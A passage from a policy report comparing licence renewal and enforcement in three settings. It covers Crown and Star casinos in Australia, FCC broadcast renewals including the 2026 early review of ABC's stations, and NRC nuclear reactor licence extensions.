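Until then, the Victorian Commission for Gambling and Liquor Regulation had supervised Crown, and it also licensed the sale of alcohol. The VGCCC replaced it and was responsible only for gambling.

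Crown had treated the old regulator with some contempt. It delayed investigations by blacking out documents unnecessarily, made excessive claims of lawyer–client confidentiality, contested points that it should have conceded and was slow to carry out recommendations. The regulator had few sanctions between a A$1 million fine, which a company of Crown's size could easily afford, and suspension or cancellation, which would have threatened the state's only casino.

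It is harder to establish how much of the failure was weakness and how much was reluctance. The opposition Victorian Nationals (2024) accused the government and its regulators of being "asleep at the wheel", and said that investigations in other states had exposed the misconduct. Their account is partisan, but Bergin did report before Victoria began its royal commission. However, the regulator produced its own critical report on the China arrests in the same month that Bergin reported.

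Parliament also gave the regulator new powers and, according to VGCCC's *Crown Casino*, raised the maximum fine from A$1 million to A$100 million. Crown now has to report its own breaches, cooperate with the regulator and carry out the recommendations of its reviews. VGCCC can also order Crown to start or stop a practice, and to pay for independent experts who report to the regulator.

### Cancellation by default

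The government first placed a special manager, an outsider, inside Crown, and Crown paid his costs. He could veto board decisions and had unrestricted access to the casino and its accounts, according to The Edge Singapore. The Casino Control Act (published on AustLII) also contains powers to give the company directions and demand information.

Over about two years, the special manager wrote four reports assessing Crown against requirements that Finkelstein had drawn up. VGCCC then had to decide whether Crown was suitable and whether it was in the public interest for the licence to continue. Unless VGCCC was "clearly satisfied" on both, the Act would cancel the licence automatically. The Act does not define "clearly satisfied", but VGCCC took it to require "actual persuasion".

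Cancelling a licence ordinarily requires the regulator to make a decision and defend it, so a hesitant regulator leaves a bad operator in place. In Crown's case, the casino would have closed if the regulator, VGCCC, had put off a decision. Crown therefore had to persuade VGCCC, much as an applicant or a charter school seeking renewal has to persuade its regulator.

The VGCCC also planned for an orderly transfer of the casino to another operator in case Crown failed, and charged Crown for the work. This made the threat more believable.

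The default rule had a weakness, though, because VGCCC had "sole discretion" to decide whether it was satisfied. A regulator that did not want to close the casino could not simply do nothing, but it could still have persuaded itself that it was satisfied. The public interest question was also narrow. VGCCC had to consider public confidence in the "credibility, integrity, and stability" of casino operations, but did not have to consider whether Victoria would be better off with another operator or with no casino.

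### Fines and remediation

Crown paid A$250 million in fines to the Victorian regulator. The Federal Court imposed a further A$450 million on Crown Melbourne and Crown Perth, in a case brought by AUSTRAC, the national financial-crime agency. VGCCC gives the breakdown:

| Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | A$80 million | A process using China UnionPay bank cards that facilitated financial crime |
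| November 2022 | A$120 million | Allowing very long gambling sessions and prohibited ways of playing machines |
| April 2023 | A$30 million | Accepting cheques in ways that increased gambling harm and may have helped money launderers |
| July 2023 | A$450 million | Failures to guard against money laundering (Federal Court) |
| After the royal commission | A$20 million | Underpaid casino tax |

The regulator's share alone was 250 times the largest single fine available before the reform.

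The American investment firm Blackstone bought Crown's parent company, and the VGCCC approved the purchase on condition that Blackstone did not interfere with Crown Melbourne's managers. The former executive chairman and his company no longer have any stake in Crown. Four of Crown Melbourne's six directors are now independent.

The most important change on the gambling floor was probably mandatory carded play. Since December 2023, Australian residents have needed an account, a verified identity and a spending limit before they can play a machine at the casino. The card makes it harder to gamble for hours unnoticed or to launder cash. The VGCCC planned to extend the system to table games by December 2025. Junkets are banned, and Crown has closed a bank account that money launderers had used.

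The special manager found no sign during his term of the serious and systemic misconduct that Finkelstein had described. The VGCCC decided on 13 March 2024 that Crown was suitable and announced the decision on 26 March. Reuters (2024) reported that the regulator's chair, Fran Thorn, said the systemic failings were "a thing of the past". New South Wales found Crown's Sydney casino suitable again the same year.

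VGCCC had been less confident about Crown's finances. Crown's auditors had certified that the company could stay in business only because related companies had promised in letters to support it, and VGCCC questioned whether anyone could enforce those promises. It eventually decided that the related companies would probably honour them, given the billions Blackstone had invested and the bills Crown had already paid. That judgement is reasonable, but a regulator required to cancel the licence if in doubt might have asked for a binding guarantee. VGCCC instead required regular financial reports.

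### What the state stood to lose

Victoria taxes the casino's gambling revenue, and thousands of people work there. The investment website ShareCafe argued in 2021 that the tax income was too large for the government to let Crown suffer permanent harm. Yet the royal commission showed that Crown had underpaid its tax, so the state's interest in the revenue did not always make it collect carefully.

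Revenue is not the only source of conflict. The Casino Control Act's purposes include promoting tourism, employment and economic development, so the VGCCC acquired a mild promotional duty along with its new powers.

Crown's contract with the state also obliges Crown Melbourne to remain the dominant casino in Australia for "commission-based" players, whom the Royal Commission defines as people gambling under approved junkets or similar arrangements for premium players. This line of business later brought organised crime into the casino. The clause does not excuse Crown, which could have pursued wealthy gamblers without helping them to break the law. But a regulator enforcing it would have found it awkward to object that Crown was pursuing those gamblers too aggressively.

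The contract also protects Crown from some changes in the law. The VGCCC acknowledges that the terms of the licence and the agreement can override legislation in some circumstances. The state reportedly promised in 2014 to compensate Crown if particular changes to gambling rules cost it money.

A compensation clause can deter a government from making worthwhile rules. Suppose a limit on losses would prevent A$50 million of harm a year to gamblers and their families, and reduce the casino's profits by A$30 million. The public gains A$20 million overall, with or without compensation, because compensation only moves money from taxpayers to the casino. But with the clause, a minister who wants the limit has to find A$30 million in the budget, on top of the lost gambling tax, and the families' gain doesn't appear in the treasury's accounts. The clause most strongly deters the strictest rules,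 because they reduce the casino's profits most.

The argument for such clauses is that investors will not build an expensive casino if the state can change the terms afterwards. The VGCCC counted the "commercial certainty" from Crown's contract as a benefit to tourism and jobs. It concluded that the contract's protection was limited and did not weigh against Crown keeping its licence, partly because parliament can change or cancel the agreement without Crown's consent. A compensation clause makes regulation more expensive for the state but not impossible, though the expense may be enough to deter a hesitant government.

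### Star Entertainment

Crown's main rival, Star Entertainment, owns casinos in Sydney and on Queensland's Gold Coast and operates another in Brisbane. A 2022 review by the barrister Adam Bell found similar problems at Star. In 2018, bags of cash had apparently changed hands in a junket's private room, out of view of the security cameras. Managers had received a report linking the junket's operator to criminal gangs. Star had also failed to tell the regulator when it destroyed chips worth A$3.7 billion, according to The New Daily (2022).

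In October 2022 the New South Wales Independent Casino Commission (NICC) fined Star A$100 million and suspended its Sydney licence. The casino kept taking bets under an appointed manager, Nick Weeks, who ran the gambling operations in place of the company. The suspension removed Star's control of the casino without reducing jobs or tax revenue.

Two years later a second inquiry found more failings, and NICC added a A$15 million fine. NICC's chief commissioner, Philip Crawford, said the regulator was extending the arrangement to protect jobs. "If Sydney Star fails, The Star group will fail," he told reporters, according to AAP.

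*NSW regulator extends suspension of Star's Sydney casino licence*, in The Nightly, counted the September 2025 extension as the fourth. The state granted a fifth in April 2026, and a sixth that September extended the manager's term to 30 June 2027. *Star Entertainment's Sydney casino licence suspension extended until 2027* (Evans, 2026) reported that Crawford thought Star had "come a long way" but still had doubts about its governance, leadership and culture.

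Queensland planned to close Star's Gold Coast casino for 90 days from 20 December 2024 by suspending its licence. Two weeks before that date, the government deferred the suspension to the end of March 2025 and warned that there should be "no assumption that there will be any further deferrals", in a statement quoted in Focus Gaming News' *The Star Gold Coast licence suspension deferred*. In March it deferred the suspension to September. Queensland Government's *The Star Gold Coast licence suspension deferred* (2025) then announced a third deferral, to 30 September 2026. The government cited Star's progress and its own special manager's advice, so the delays were not simply leniency, but they gave Star good reason to doubt that the next deadline would be enforced.

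Star's poor finances made every penalty a greater threat to its survival. It lost A$427.9 million in the year to June 2025 and A$307.3 million the following year, and it survived with the help of a A$300 million investment led by the American casino company Bally's and an existing shareholder, according to The Business Times' *Australia's Star Entertainment warns tough conditions to persist after annual loss*. When AUSTRAC asked the Federal Court for a A$400 million penalty, Star replied that anything above A$100 million would force it into liquidation.

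On 28 October 2026 the court set the penalty at A$260 million, about a third of Star's market value. The judge said Star had "put profit ahead of compliance" (Otago Daily Times, *Aussie casino given monster fine for money-laundering breaches*), but gave the company 19 months to pay in four instalments of A$65 million each. Star needed its lender's consent to pay the first instalment (Tupikova, 2026, *The Star Pays First AUSTRAC Penalty Instalments, Lender Consents*).

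Financial soundness is part of suitability, so near-insolvency should count against keeping a licence. In practice it has given the authorities a reason for caution, because a heavy sanction might make the company collapse. Penalties on individuals avoid this problem. In June 2026 a court fined Star's former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years, without putting jobs at the casino at risk.

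### Did the threat reform Crown, or was Crown too large to close?

The first argument for the default rule is that Crown changed a lot. In the first period after the royal commission, VGCCC thought the company was still not behaving like a suitable operator. Later, Crown stopped fighting the regulator over weak points, reported breaches and backed its submissions with evidence. A company that expects to keep its licence whatever happens has little reason to do this. VGCCC's work on a replacement operator would also have been an odd expense if it had already decided to keep Crown.

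But other things changed in the same two years, and their effects cannot be separated from those of the default rule. Crown got a new owner and a new board, and it paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fines. New laws required carded play and an independent board, and would have bound Crown whether or not it feared cancellation. The evidence of reform also comes mainly from the special manager and the regulator, whose work would have looked like a failure if Crown had not improved. The default rule may have sped up the reforms, but the new laws could have produced many of them without it.

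Those who think Crown was too large to close can point to Finkelstein's own reasoning. He believed that the integrity of the system required cancelling Crown's licence, but he recommended something else. ShareCafe predicted at the time that Crown would keep its Sydney licence too, and it did. Governments in two other states also found ways to keep Star's casinos open, which supports the same view.

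Crown's share price is some evidence against the strongest version of this view, that Victoria would never cancel the Melbourne licence. The shares rose 11% when investors learned that Crown would not lose the licence at once. If they had been certain that it was safe, the news should have made little difference. The earlier price was about 10% below the new one, so if cancellation would have halved the company's value, investors had put the chance of it at around 20%. The halving is a guess, and other parts of the report may have moved the price, but investors seem to have taken the threat somewhat seriously before the default rule existed.

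Crown's conduct since 2024 is a better test of its reforms than the decision to restore its suitability, but there is little of it to judge so far. The VGCCC ordered the company to finish its reforms and report on them after the special manager left. Another *Decision and reasons for decision* (2024) records that the regulator took disciplinary action again in September 2024, in a case about people excluded from the casino. This action, six months after the VGCCC had declared Crown suitable, shows that the regulator was still enforcing the rules, but the breach also shows that the reforms were incomplete.

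Under Victoria's rule, Crown had to be found suitable or lose its licence. This prevented the kind of prolonged uncertainty that followed in New South Wales, where Star has stayed open for four years without being found suitable. But it also put pressure on the Victorian regulator, VGCCC, to approve a company it still had some doubts about, because cancelling the licence was so drastic. The New South Wales regulator, NICC, has never had to make that choice, and it has not found Star suitable.

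## Broadcasting licences in the United States: near-automatic renewal and political pressure

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, hardly ever refuses to renew a licence, although it has much less to lose by refusing than Victoria had by closing its only casino. Victoria would have lost jobs and tax revenue, whereas most American cities have several stations, and if one lost its licence another company could take over the frequency. Since 2025 the FCC's critics have worried less about bad stations keeping their licences than about the FCC using renewal to influence what stations broadcast.

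### The public interest standard and comparative hearings

Two nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so the federal government decides who may broadcast. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) grants a licence if it finds that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Congress has never defined the phrase. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the Commission, listed the standard's traditional parts as competition, service to local communities and diversity of viewpoints, according to NewscastStudio's *FCC chairman defends broadcast license review amid presidential criticism of networks* (2025). The FCC also considers whether an owner is honest enough to hold a licence.

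Until 1996, anyone could apply for a station's frequency when its licence came up for renewal. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1945 that the FCC must hear competing applicants before choosing between them, so a rival's application led to a comparative hearing. The FCC compared the applicants' other media holdings, their past records and whether the owners would help run the station. A station that had done nothing wrong could in principle lose to a better applicant.

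In practice the FCC compared a challenger's promises with the existing station's record, and it nearly always chose the existing station. It alarmed the industry in 1969 when it gave a Boston television channel to a challenger in the WHDH case. The next year the FCC announced that it would renew the licence of any station that had given "substantial" service, without comparing it with its challengers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down this policy in 1971 because the law entitled challengers to a full comparison.

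The FCC then reached much the same result case by case. It gave existing stations credit, called a "renewal expectancy", for good past service, and this credit usually outweighed whatever the challenger offered. The D.C. Circuit accepted this version of the renewal presumption in 1982. The FCC had argued that a challenger might not keep its promises, and that owners would invest less in a station if they could lose it despite good service.

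Congress also made reviews less frequent by lengthening licences. In 1981 it extended television licences from three years to five and radio licences from three to seven, according to the U.S. Code, and in 1996 it allowed eight years for both.

### The test in section 309(k)

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 abolished comparative hearings for renewals. In their place it added section 309(k) to the Communications Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Application for license*. The FCC must renew a station's licence if it finds that, during the term just ended:

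- the station served the public interest, convenience and necessity;
- the licence holder committed no serious violations of the Act or the FCC's rules; and
- it committed no other violations that together amount to a pattern of abuse.

When deciding whether to renew a station's licence, the FCC cannot consider whether another company would do better. If the station fails the renewal test, the FCC can still renew the licence with conditions or for a shorter term, and it can use a separate power to fine the station. It can refuse renewal only after giving the station notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and only if no mitigating factors justify a lesser sanction. Other companies can apply for the frequency only after the refusal.

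At a hearing, the station normally has to prove that it deserves renewal, but the FCC holds a hearing only if there is a "substantial and material" dispute about the facts or if it cannot otherwise find that the station meets the test. Most stations therefore never have to prove much. A station also keeps its licence and stays on the air until the FCC decides and the courts have heard any appeal. Under the law that Victoria passed for Crown, by contrast, the casino would have closed if the regulator had remained undecided.

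### WLBT and RKO General

WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, served an area where about 45% of the people were Black. Its critics said it promoted segregation, cut off network programmes about civil rights and gave Black residents very little airtime. The United Church of Christ recruited volunteers to monitor a week of WLBT's programmes. In 1964 the church and two local Black leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert L. T. Smith, asked the FCC to refuse to renew the station's licence.

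The FCC replied that viewers had no standing, or legal right to take part. At the time it heard only from those who would suffer economic harm or signal interference, mostly other broadcasters. It renewed WLBT's licence for one year without a hearing.

In 1966 the D.C. Circuit ruled that responsible representatives of the audience could take part in a renewal case. Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, reasoned that the FCC could not monitor thousands of stations by itself and that competitors would not necessarily speak for viewers. The FCC held the hearing he ordered, put most of the burden of proof on the viewers, and in 1968 renewed the station's licence for a full three years. The court vacated that renewal in 1969 because it thought the FCC had treated the viewers as opponents instead of allies, and it told the FCC to invite new applicants. A non-profit group took over the station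 in 1971, and choosing a permanent owner took most of the rest of the decade.

WLBT lost its licence because outsiders gathered the evidence and a court twice overruled the FCC, the licensing authority, which would otherwise have renewed the licence both times.

The case against RKO General, which owned television and radio stations in several large cities, was mostly about its parent company, General Tire. General Tire, a manufacturer, had paid bribes abroad, made illegal political contributions and pressed its suppliers to advertise on RKO's stations. In 1980 the FCC voted four to three to refuse renewal of RKO's television licences in Boston, New York and Los Angeles. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the Boston refusal, solely because RKO had not been candid with the FCC. RKO lost that licence in 1982.

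In 1982 Congress passed a law requiring the FCC to renew the licence of any station that moved to a state with no commercial station on the most valuable television channels. RKO kept the licence of its New York station, WOR-TV, by moving it to New Jersey, and received a new five-year term.

In 1987 an FCC judge found RKO unfit to hold its 14 remaining licences because the company had deceived both advertisers and the FCC, and recommended taking them all away. The FCC instead let RKO sell its stations through settlements. Disney bought the Los Angeles station for $324 million, with about two-thirds of the money going to RKO and the rest to a rival that had first applied for the channel in 1965. RKO thus left broadcasting with much of the value of its licences, so its penalty was far smaller than revocation would have been.

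### Why refusal is so rare

The most useful counts of lost licences come from two articles in the *Journal of Broadcasting*, the second by Weiss, Ostroff and Clift (1980), and cover only 1934 to 1978. They found roughly 140 stations that lost their licences through revocation or a refused renewal. That is about three a year, when the FCC was renewing well over a thousand licences in most years, so the rate was well below 1%. By comparison, charter school authorisers closed between 6% and 13% of the schools they reviewed around 2010. The broadcasting figure understates the FCC's power somewhat, because some owners sell a station or surrender its licence before the FCC can rule.

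The 1996 law made refusal even less likely because rivals could no longer win a station's frequency by challenging its renewal. That prospect had given them a good reason to pay lawyers and investigate the station. Some rivals filed weak challenges in the hope of a payoff, which was a fair argument for ending the system, but a viewers' group that petitions against renewal now does not get the frequency even if it succeeds.

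Refusing to renew a licence is also much more work for the FCC than imposing a fine or granting a short renewal, because it must hold a hearing and defend the result in court. If the complaint is about programmes, the Act's ban on censorship and the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, also limit what the FCC can do.

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has said that if a broadcaster cannot lose its licence whatever it does, "then it's not a license. It's a property right". He has a point, judging only by the history of near-automatic renewal, but the objection to his actions concerns which stations he chose and why.

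### Earlier pressure over what stations broadcast

Congress anticipated one conflict of interest at the FCC. Section 309 forbids the FCC to base its finding of public interest on expected revenue when it chooses a use for a band of frequencies it will auction. No similar rule stops a president who dislikes a broadcaster's news coverage from pressuring the FCC.

Some of the FCC's rules also concern content. Stations must offer rival candidates equal opportunities for airtime, for example, and may not broadcast hoaxes. Until 1987 the "fairness doctrine" required them to cover controversial issues and present opposing views. In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the licence of WXUR, a Pennsylvania radio station controlled by a seminary under the right-wing preacher Carl McIntire. The FCC said WXUR had broken the fairness doctrine and misled the commission about its programme plans, and the D.C. Circuit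 upheld the refusal in 1972. Local civic groups that disliked McIntire's views had opposed the renewal, helped by the same right to take part that had helped the church and viewers challenge WLBT, a segregationist station.

President Richard Nixon wanted to use licence renewals against the Washington Post. In September 1972, while the paper was investigating the Watergate burglary, a White House tape recorded him predicting that it would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included some of his associates had applied for the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The Post kept both after a long and expensive defence. Current law doesn't allow such competing applications, but a president can still put pressure on the FCC.

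### The networks in 2025 and 2026

The FCC licenses individual stations, not national networks, but ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox all own stations in the largest cities. In January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office, FCC staff rejected four complaints on the same day. Three concerned the 2024 election coverage of ABC, CBS and NBC stations. The fourth asked the FCC to refuse renewal for Fox's Philadelphia station, whose parent company had aired false claims about the 2020 election. Trump then made Brendan Carr chairman, and the FCC revived the first three complaints but not the one against Fox.

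The FCC also has influence over companies that want to sell, because it must approve the transfer of their licences. In July 2025 Paramount, the owner of CBS, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought over a news interview. The FCC approved Paramount's sale to Skydance later that month. Paramount was also among several companies that agreed to end diversity programmes to win approval for mergers, according to TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026).

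ABC came under the most pressure. In September 2025 its late-night host Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said that companies could "take action" on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead" (quoted in ABC's complaint against the agency, ABC 2026). ABC temporarily suspended his programme.

On 28 April 2026 the FCC ordered Disney, ABC's owner, to apply within 30 days to renew the licences of all eight stations ABC owns. The licences had been due for renewal between 2028 and 2031. The New York station replied that the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than fifty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABC files applications 'under protest' for early renewal of TV station licenses* (2026).

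### The Commission's grounds and the case against them

The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026) presents the order as part of an employment investigation. Carr told Disney in March 2025 that the FCC would investigate whether the company discriminated by race or sex in hiring, pay and promotion. The FCC sent Disney two sets of questions and thought its second response, on 21 April 2026, was inadequate. An FCC rule allows it to require a station to apply for renewal early when it regards this as "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". The courts have long held that renewing the licence of a station that intentionally discriminates would not serve the public interest.

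The FCC added that its order took nothing from ABC. The stations could broadcast throughout the review and any appeal, and Carr had said he was open-minded about the result.

Critics of the order against ABC point first to its timing. Kimmel joked about Trump and his wife on 23 April, according to *Comments on ABC Early License Renewal* (2026) by the ACLU, NCAC, Knight and Future of Free Speech. The order came the day after Trump objected to further comments by Kimmel. FCC staff did not send Disney their eleven-page explanation of what was wrong with its answers until 15 May, more than two weeks after the order. Free Press, a media advocacy group, noted that Sinclair, another broadcaster, had recently paid $100,000 to settle a race discrimination case and did not have to renew its licences early.

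None of this shows that the discrimination investigation was baseless. It had begun a year before the April joke, and Disney may well have answered the FCC's questions poorly. But the FCC could have sought better answers without putting eight licences under review, and the seriousness of the allegations alone does not easily explain the contrast its critics draw with Sinclair.

ABC and Disney sued on 18 August. To win a First Amendment retaliation claim, they had to show that they had engaged in protected speech, that the FCC had done something likely to deter an ordinary speaker, and that it had done so because of their speech. The FCC argued that it would have acted anyway because of the investigation, and that a company with annual revenue of $94 billion is not easily deterred. It also argued that ABC had sued too early and in the wrong court. It relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision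 that nobody has a First Amendment right to a broadcasting licence. That rule is based partly on the scarcity of frequencies, and this scarcity has no obvious counterpart in the debate over AI licences.

On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan stopped the early review while the lawsuit continues. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation, and counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she wrote that Carr had taken Trump's rhetoric "as his marching orders". She also rejected the argument that ABC had to wait for a final decision on its licences, because the review itself could discourage speech.

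The ruling is preliminary. Three days after it, Carr said the FCC would be able to appeal and would win in the end, TV Tech reported in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*.

### Why an unlikely threat can still change programmes

ABC's lawyers told the court that the pressure had already changed what the company broadcast. They said that Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, appeared on YouTube instead of television, and that the talk show The View stopped inviting candidates before the autumn elections. NPR reported these examples, but they came from the lawyers, who had an interest in making the damage look large. The FCC called any effects on speech minimal and "self-inflicted". ABC did not always give way. In July, its television network declined to carry an address by Trump from the Oval Office.

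Still, the examples are plausible, because changing a programme costs so little compared with losing a licence. The same calculation applies to political demands as to safety rules. Suppose, for illustration, that a group of stations is worth $5 billion and that dropping a guest costs $100,000 in advertising. Dropping the guest makes financial sense if keeping him would raise the chance of losing the licences by more than one in 50,000. A safety measure costing $500 million makes financial sense only if skipping it would raise that chance by more than one in ten. A licensing authority that almost never revokes a licence may therefore be able to obtain inexpensive political favours even if it fails to enforce expensive rules.

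The threat can also last for years. Under *47 USC 307*, the FCC cannot grant a renewal more than thirty days before the current licence expires. If that limit applies to renewals called in early, the FCC could refuse ABC's applications at any time after a hearing but could not grant any before 2028. The FCC's brief, however, describes thirty days as the minimum, not the maximum.

### How well the safeguards worked

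The fixed criteria in section 309(k) protect a station better at the end of a review than at the start. ABC argues in its *Opposition to Petitions to Deny* (2026) that its stations easily meet these criteria, in which case the FCC cannot order a hearing. But the criteria do not control when a review begins. The FCC decides that based on what it regards as "essential" to an investigation, which gives it wide discretion. The public interest test is also loose. On the day ABC filed its applications, the FCC issued a notice that listed "news distortion" among the things broadcasters must avoid. TechFreedom's *Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) argues that the FCC must give fair notice of a rule before refusing renewal for breaking it, and that courts demand clearer notice where speech is involved.

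The FCC gave written reasons for its order that did not mention Kimmel. These reasons were useful mainly because a judge could compare them with the dates and with Trump's and Carr's public statements. A more discreet chairman could have issued the same order with the same reasons and left ABC with a much weaker case.

Third parties can still petition against renewal, as the viewers did in Jackson. Petitioners must support their claims with sworn statements of specific facts, and the FCC must explain why it rejects a petition. Six petitions opposed ABC's renewals. ABC complained that they came from interest groups and not from its local communities. Most of the more than 150,000 short public comments supported renewal, though the stations' own advertisements probably prompted many of them.

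A petitioner can do little to make an unwilling FCC decide. The MAD Project, the group opposing the Fox station in Philadelphia, appealed to the full Commission after staff rejected its petition. The group generally cannot challenge the rejection in court until the Commission rules, and no statute sets a deadline for that ruling. It asked the D.C. Circuit to force a decision, and the FCC opposed the request, according to Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*. The FCC left the challenge to Fox's licence unresolved while it was demanding renewals from ABC years ahead of schedule.

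Judicial review has been the most effective safeguard, but it has been slow and incomplete. ABC obtained its injunction seven months after the order and three months after suing, and a small station might have given in before then. AliKhan also declined to ban informal threats against ABC's editorial choices, as CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses after network alleged retaliation* reported. Carr can therefore keep criticising programmes in public, and broadcasters will know that he still controls their renewals and mergers.

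The Commission's structure offered little protection. By law it has five seats, and no party may hold more than three, so that members can check each other. But the head of the FCC's video division signed the April order, according to TheWrap's *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order, Spikes FCC Dismissal* (2026), and the commissioners did not have to vote. Gomez could object only in public statements. With two Republicans and one Democrat then serving, she would probably have lost a vote, but it would have made her colleagues responsible for the decision.

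A fixed renewal calendar would have protected ABC more than any of these. The Communications Act puts the burden of proof on the FCC when it tries to revoke a licence mid-term. By calling in the renewals years early, the FCC could seek much the same result while leaving ABC to prove that it deserved to keep its licences.

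## Nuclear power in the United States and Japan: separating the regulator from the promoter

The United States and Japan have both separated nuclear safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. Congress split the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, after more than a decade of complaints about its licensing. Japan took responsibility for regulating nuclear safety away from its industry ministry in 2012, after three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Both countries have since handed some decisions back to officials who want more nuclear electricity.

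### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and a 1954 law allowed private companies to build reactors. That law required the AEC "to encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy", according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later replaced the AEC as regulator. The AEC also had to write rules to protect the public from radiation, and it continued to make nuclear weapons.

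NRC's *History* explains that the AEC tried to protect the public without "imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". Avoiding excessive requirements is sensible, but the five commissioners who decided what was excessive also had the job of making the industry grow. In 1961 they moved the regulatory staff from the general manager's office to a director of regulation. He still reported to the same commissioners, so they still had a conflict of interest. A similar conflict remained in 2011, when both of the new offshore drilling bureaus answered to the Secretary of the Interior.

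During the 1960s, a growing number of critics called the AEC's rules too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment, according to the NRC. In the 1971 Calvert Cliffs case, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law, because its licensing boards ignored most environmental effects of a reactor unless an opponent raised them. At public hearings in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts expressed doubts about the emergency cooling systems in the reactors it was licensing.

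By 1974 supporters of nuclear power also wanted to split the AEC. They may have reasoned that its safety approvals no longer reassured anyone. The 1973 oil embargo had also created demand for an energy research agency. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts how the Act replaced the AEC with the NRC and a research agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC has five members, no more than three from one party, and the Act let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

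### An eighty-year licence

An American power reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the owner can renew it for 20 years at a time. Congress chose the 40-year limit for financial and competition reasons, not because engineers expected reactors to wear out by then.

The NRC can renew a licence long before it expires. It licensed V.C. Summer, a reactor in South Carolina, in 1982 to run until 2022, and in 2004, 18 years before that term ended, extended the licence to 2042, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC seeks public comment on V.C. Summer SLR*. In August 2023, 19 years before the extended licence expires, the owner applied for a second renewal, to 2062. Early decisions help owners plan expensive repairs. But once the NRC has granted a renewal, it cannot refuse it at a later review because of what the owner does in the meantime, and would have to suspend or revoke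 the licence instead.

A reactor owner that applies for renewal at least five years before its licence expires can keep operating until the NRC decides. Under this rule, Indian Point 2, near New York City, ran for five years past its licence's 2013 expiry date. American broadcasters can also keep operating while their renewal applications are pending.

The safety review mostly covers ageing. Radiation makes a reactor's steel vessel more brittle over time, buried pipes corrode, and the insulation on electrical cables breaks down. The owner must show that it has programmes to find and manage such damage in the plant's "passive" parts. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #157* gives pipes, supports and tanks as examples. For second renewals, the NRC publishes a guide to acceptable programmes, which NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications* describes as the technical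 basis for accepting programmes consistent with it. The NRC also reviews the environmental effects of running the plant longer.

The review leaves out "active" parts such as valves, motors and fans, as well as emergency plans, security and most of the owner's record as an operator. A charter school or a casino must defend its conduct at review, but a nuclear operator mainly has to defend its plans for steel and concrete. The NRC reasons that it inspects everything else year-round, and that any problem serious enough to prevent renewal should be dealt with before then. This argument is sound if the inspections are good. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, the NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported in 2013 that the agency's oversight of ageing in active parts was "not focused or coordinated".

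The NRC renewed 18 reactor licences in the 15 months before May 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves St. Lucie SLRs* (2026). It has never refused a renewal application, partly because owners withdraw applications or close plants that they don't expect to be worth repairing. The NRC can also keep asking questions until an owner improves its programmes. The owner of Diablo Canyon in California dropped its first application in 2018, when it planned to close the plant, then changed its mind and got a renewal in April 2026. It still needs the state legislature's permission to run the plant after 2030.

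The NRC came closest to a refusal in 2022, when environmental groups appealed and the commissioners ruled that staff could not base second renewals on an environmental study that covered only first ones. The orders affected six plants, according to another version of NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications*. Turkey Point in Florida and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania had already received their second renewals, and the NRC restored their earlier expiry dates until it had redone the environmental work. The ruling caused a delay on environmental grounds and did not question the reactors' safety.

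The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's License Renewal Program* (2007) was broadly positive about the process but found that staff often failed to document how they had reached their conclusions. Some of their reports repeated the owner's application almost word for word, so readers could not tell whether reviewers had checked the text carefully before copying it. According to the campaign group NIRS, a coalition opposed to renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey cited the audit when it joined other groups in asking the NRC to halt all renewals until an independent review of the process was complete. The NRC rejected the petition and renewed Oyster Creek's licence in 2009.

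Renewals have become faster since then. The second renewal for Robinson 2 in South Carolina, in April 2026, was the quickest in the agency's history, according to the NRC (2026), and extended the licence to 2050. In June, ExchangeMonitor's *NRC renews Hatch nuclear license in under a year* (2026) reported a similar pace for a plant in Georgia. Speed alone is weak evidence of how good or bad a review was. Robinson was on its second renewal, and the NRC has reviewed dozens of similar reactors.

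Two new rules also reduce outside scrutiny of renewals. The NRC has had to refer each application to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts. A rule published on 17 November 2026 removes that requirement from February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC can still ask the panel for advice. The other rule, which applies to cases announced from 3 December 2026, sets strict hearing deadlines and generally puts contested renewals on a 12-month schedule. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped two of its harsher proposals, including limits on who could represent objectors without a lawyer.

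### The ADVANCE Act and the orders of May 2025

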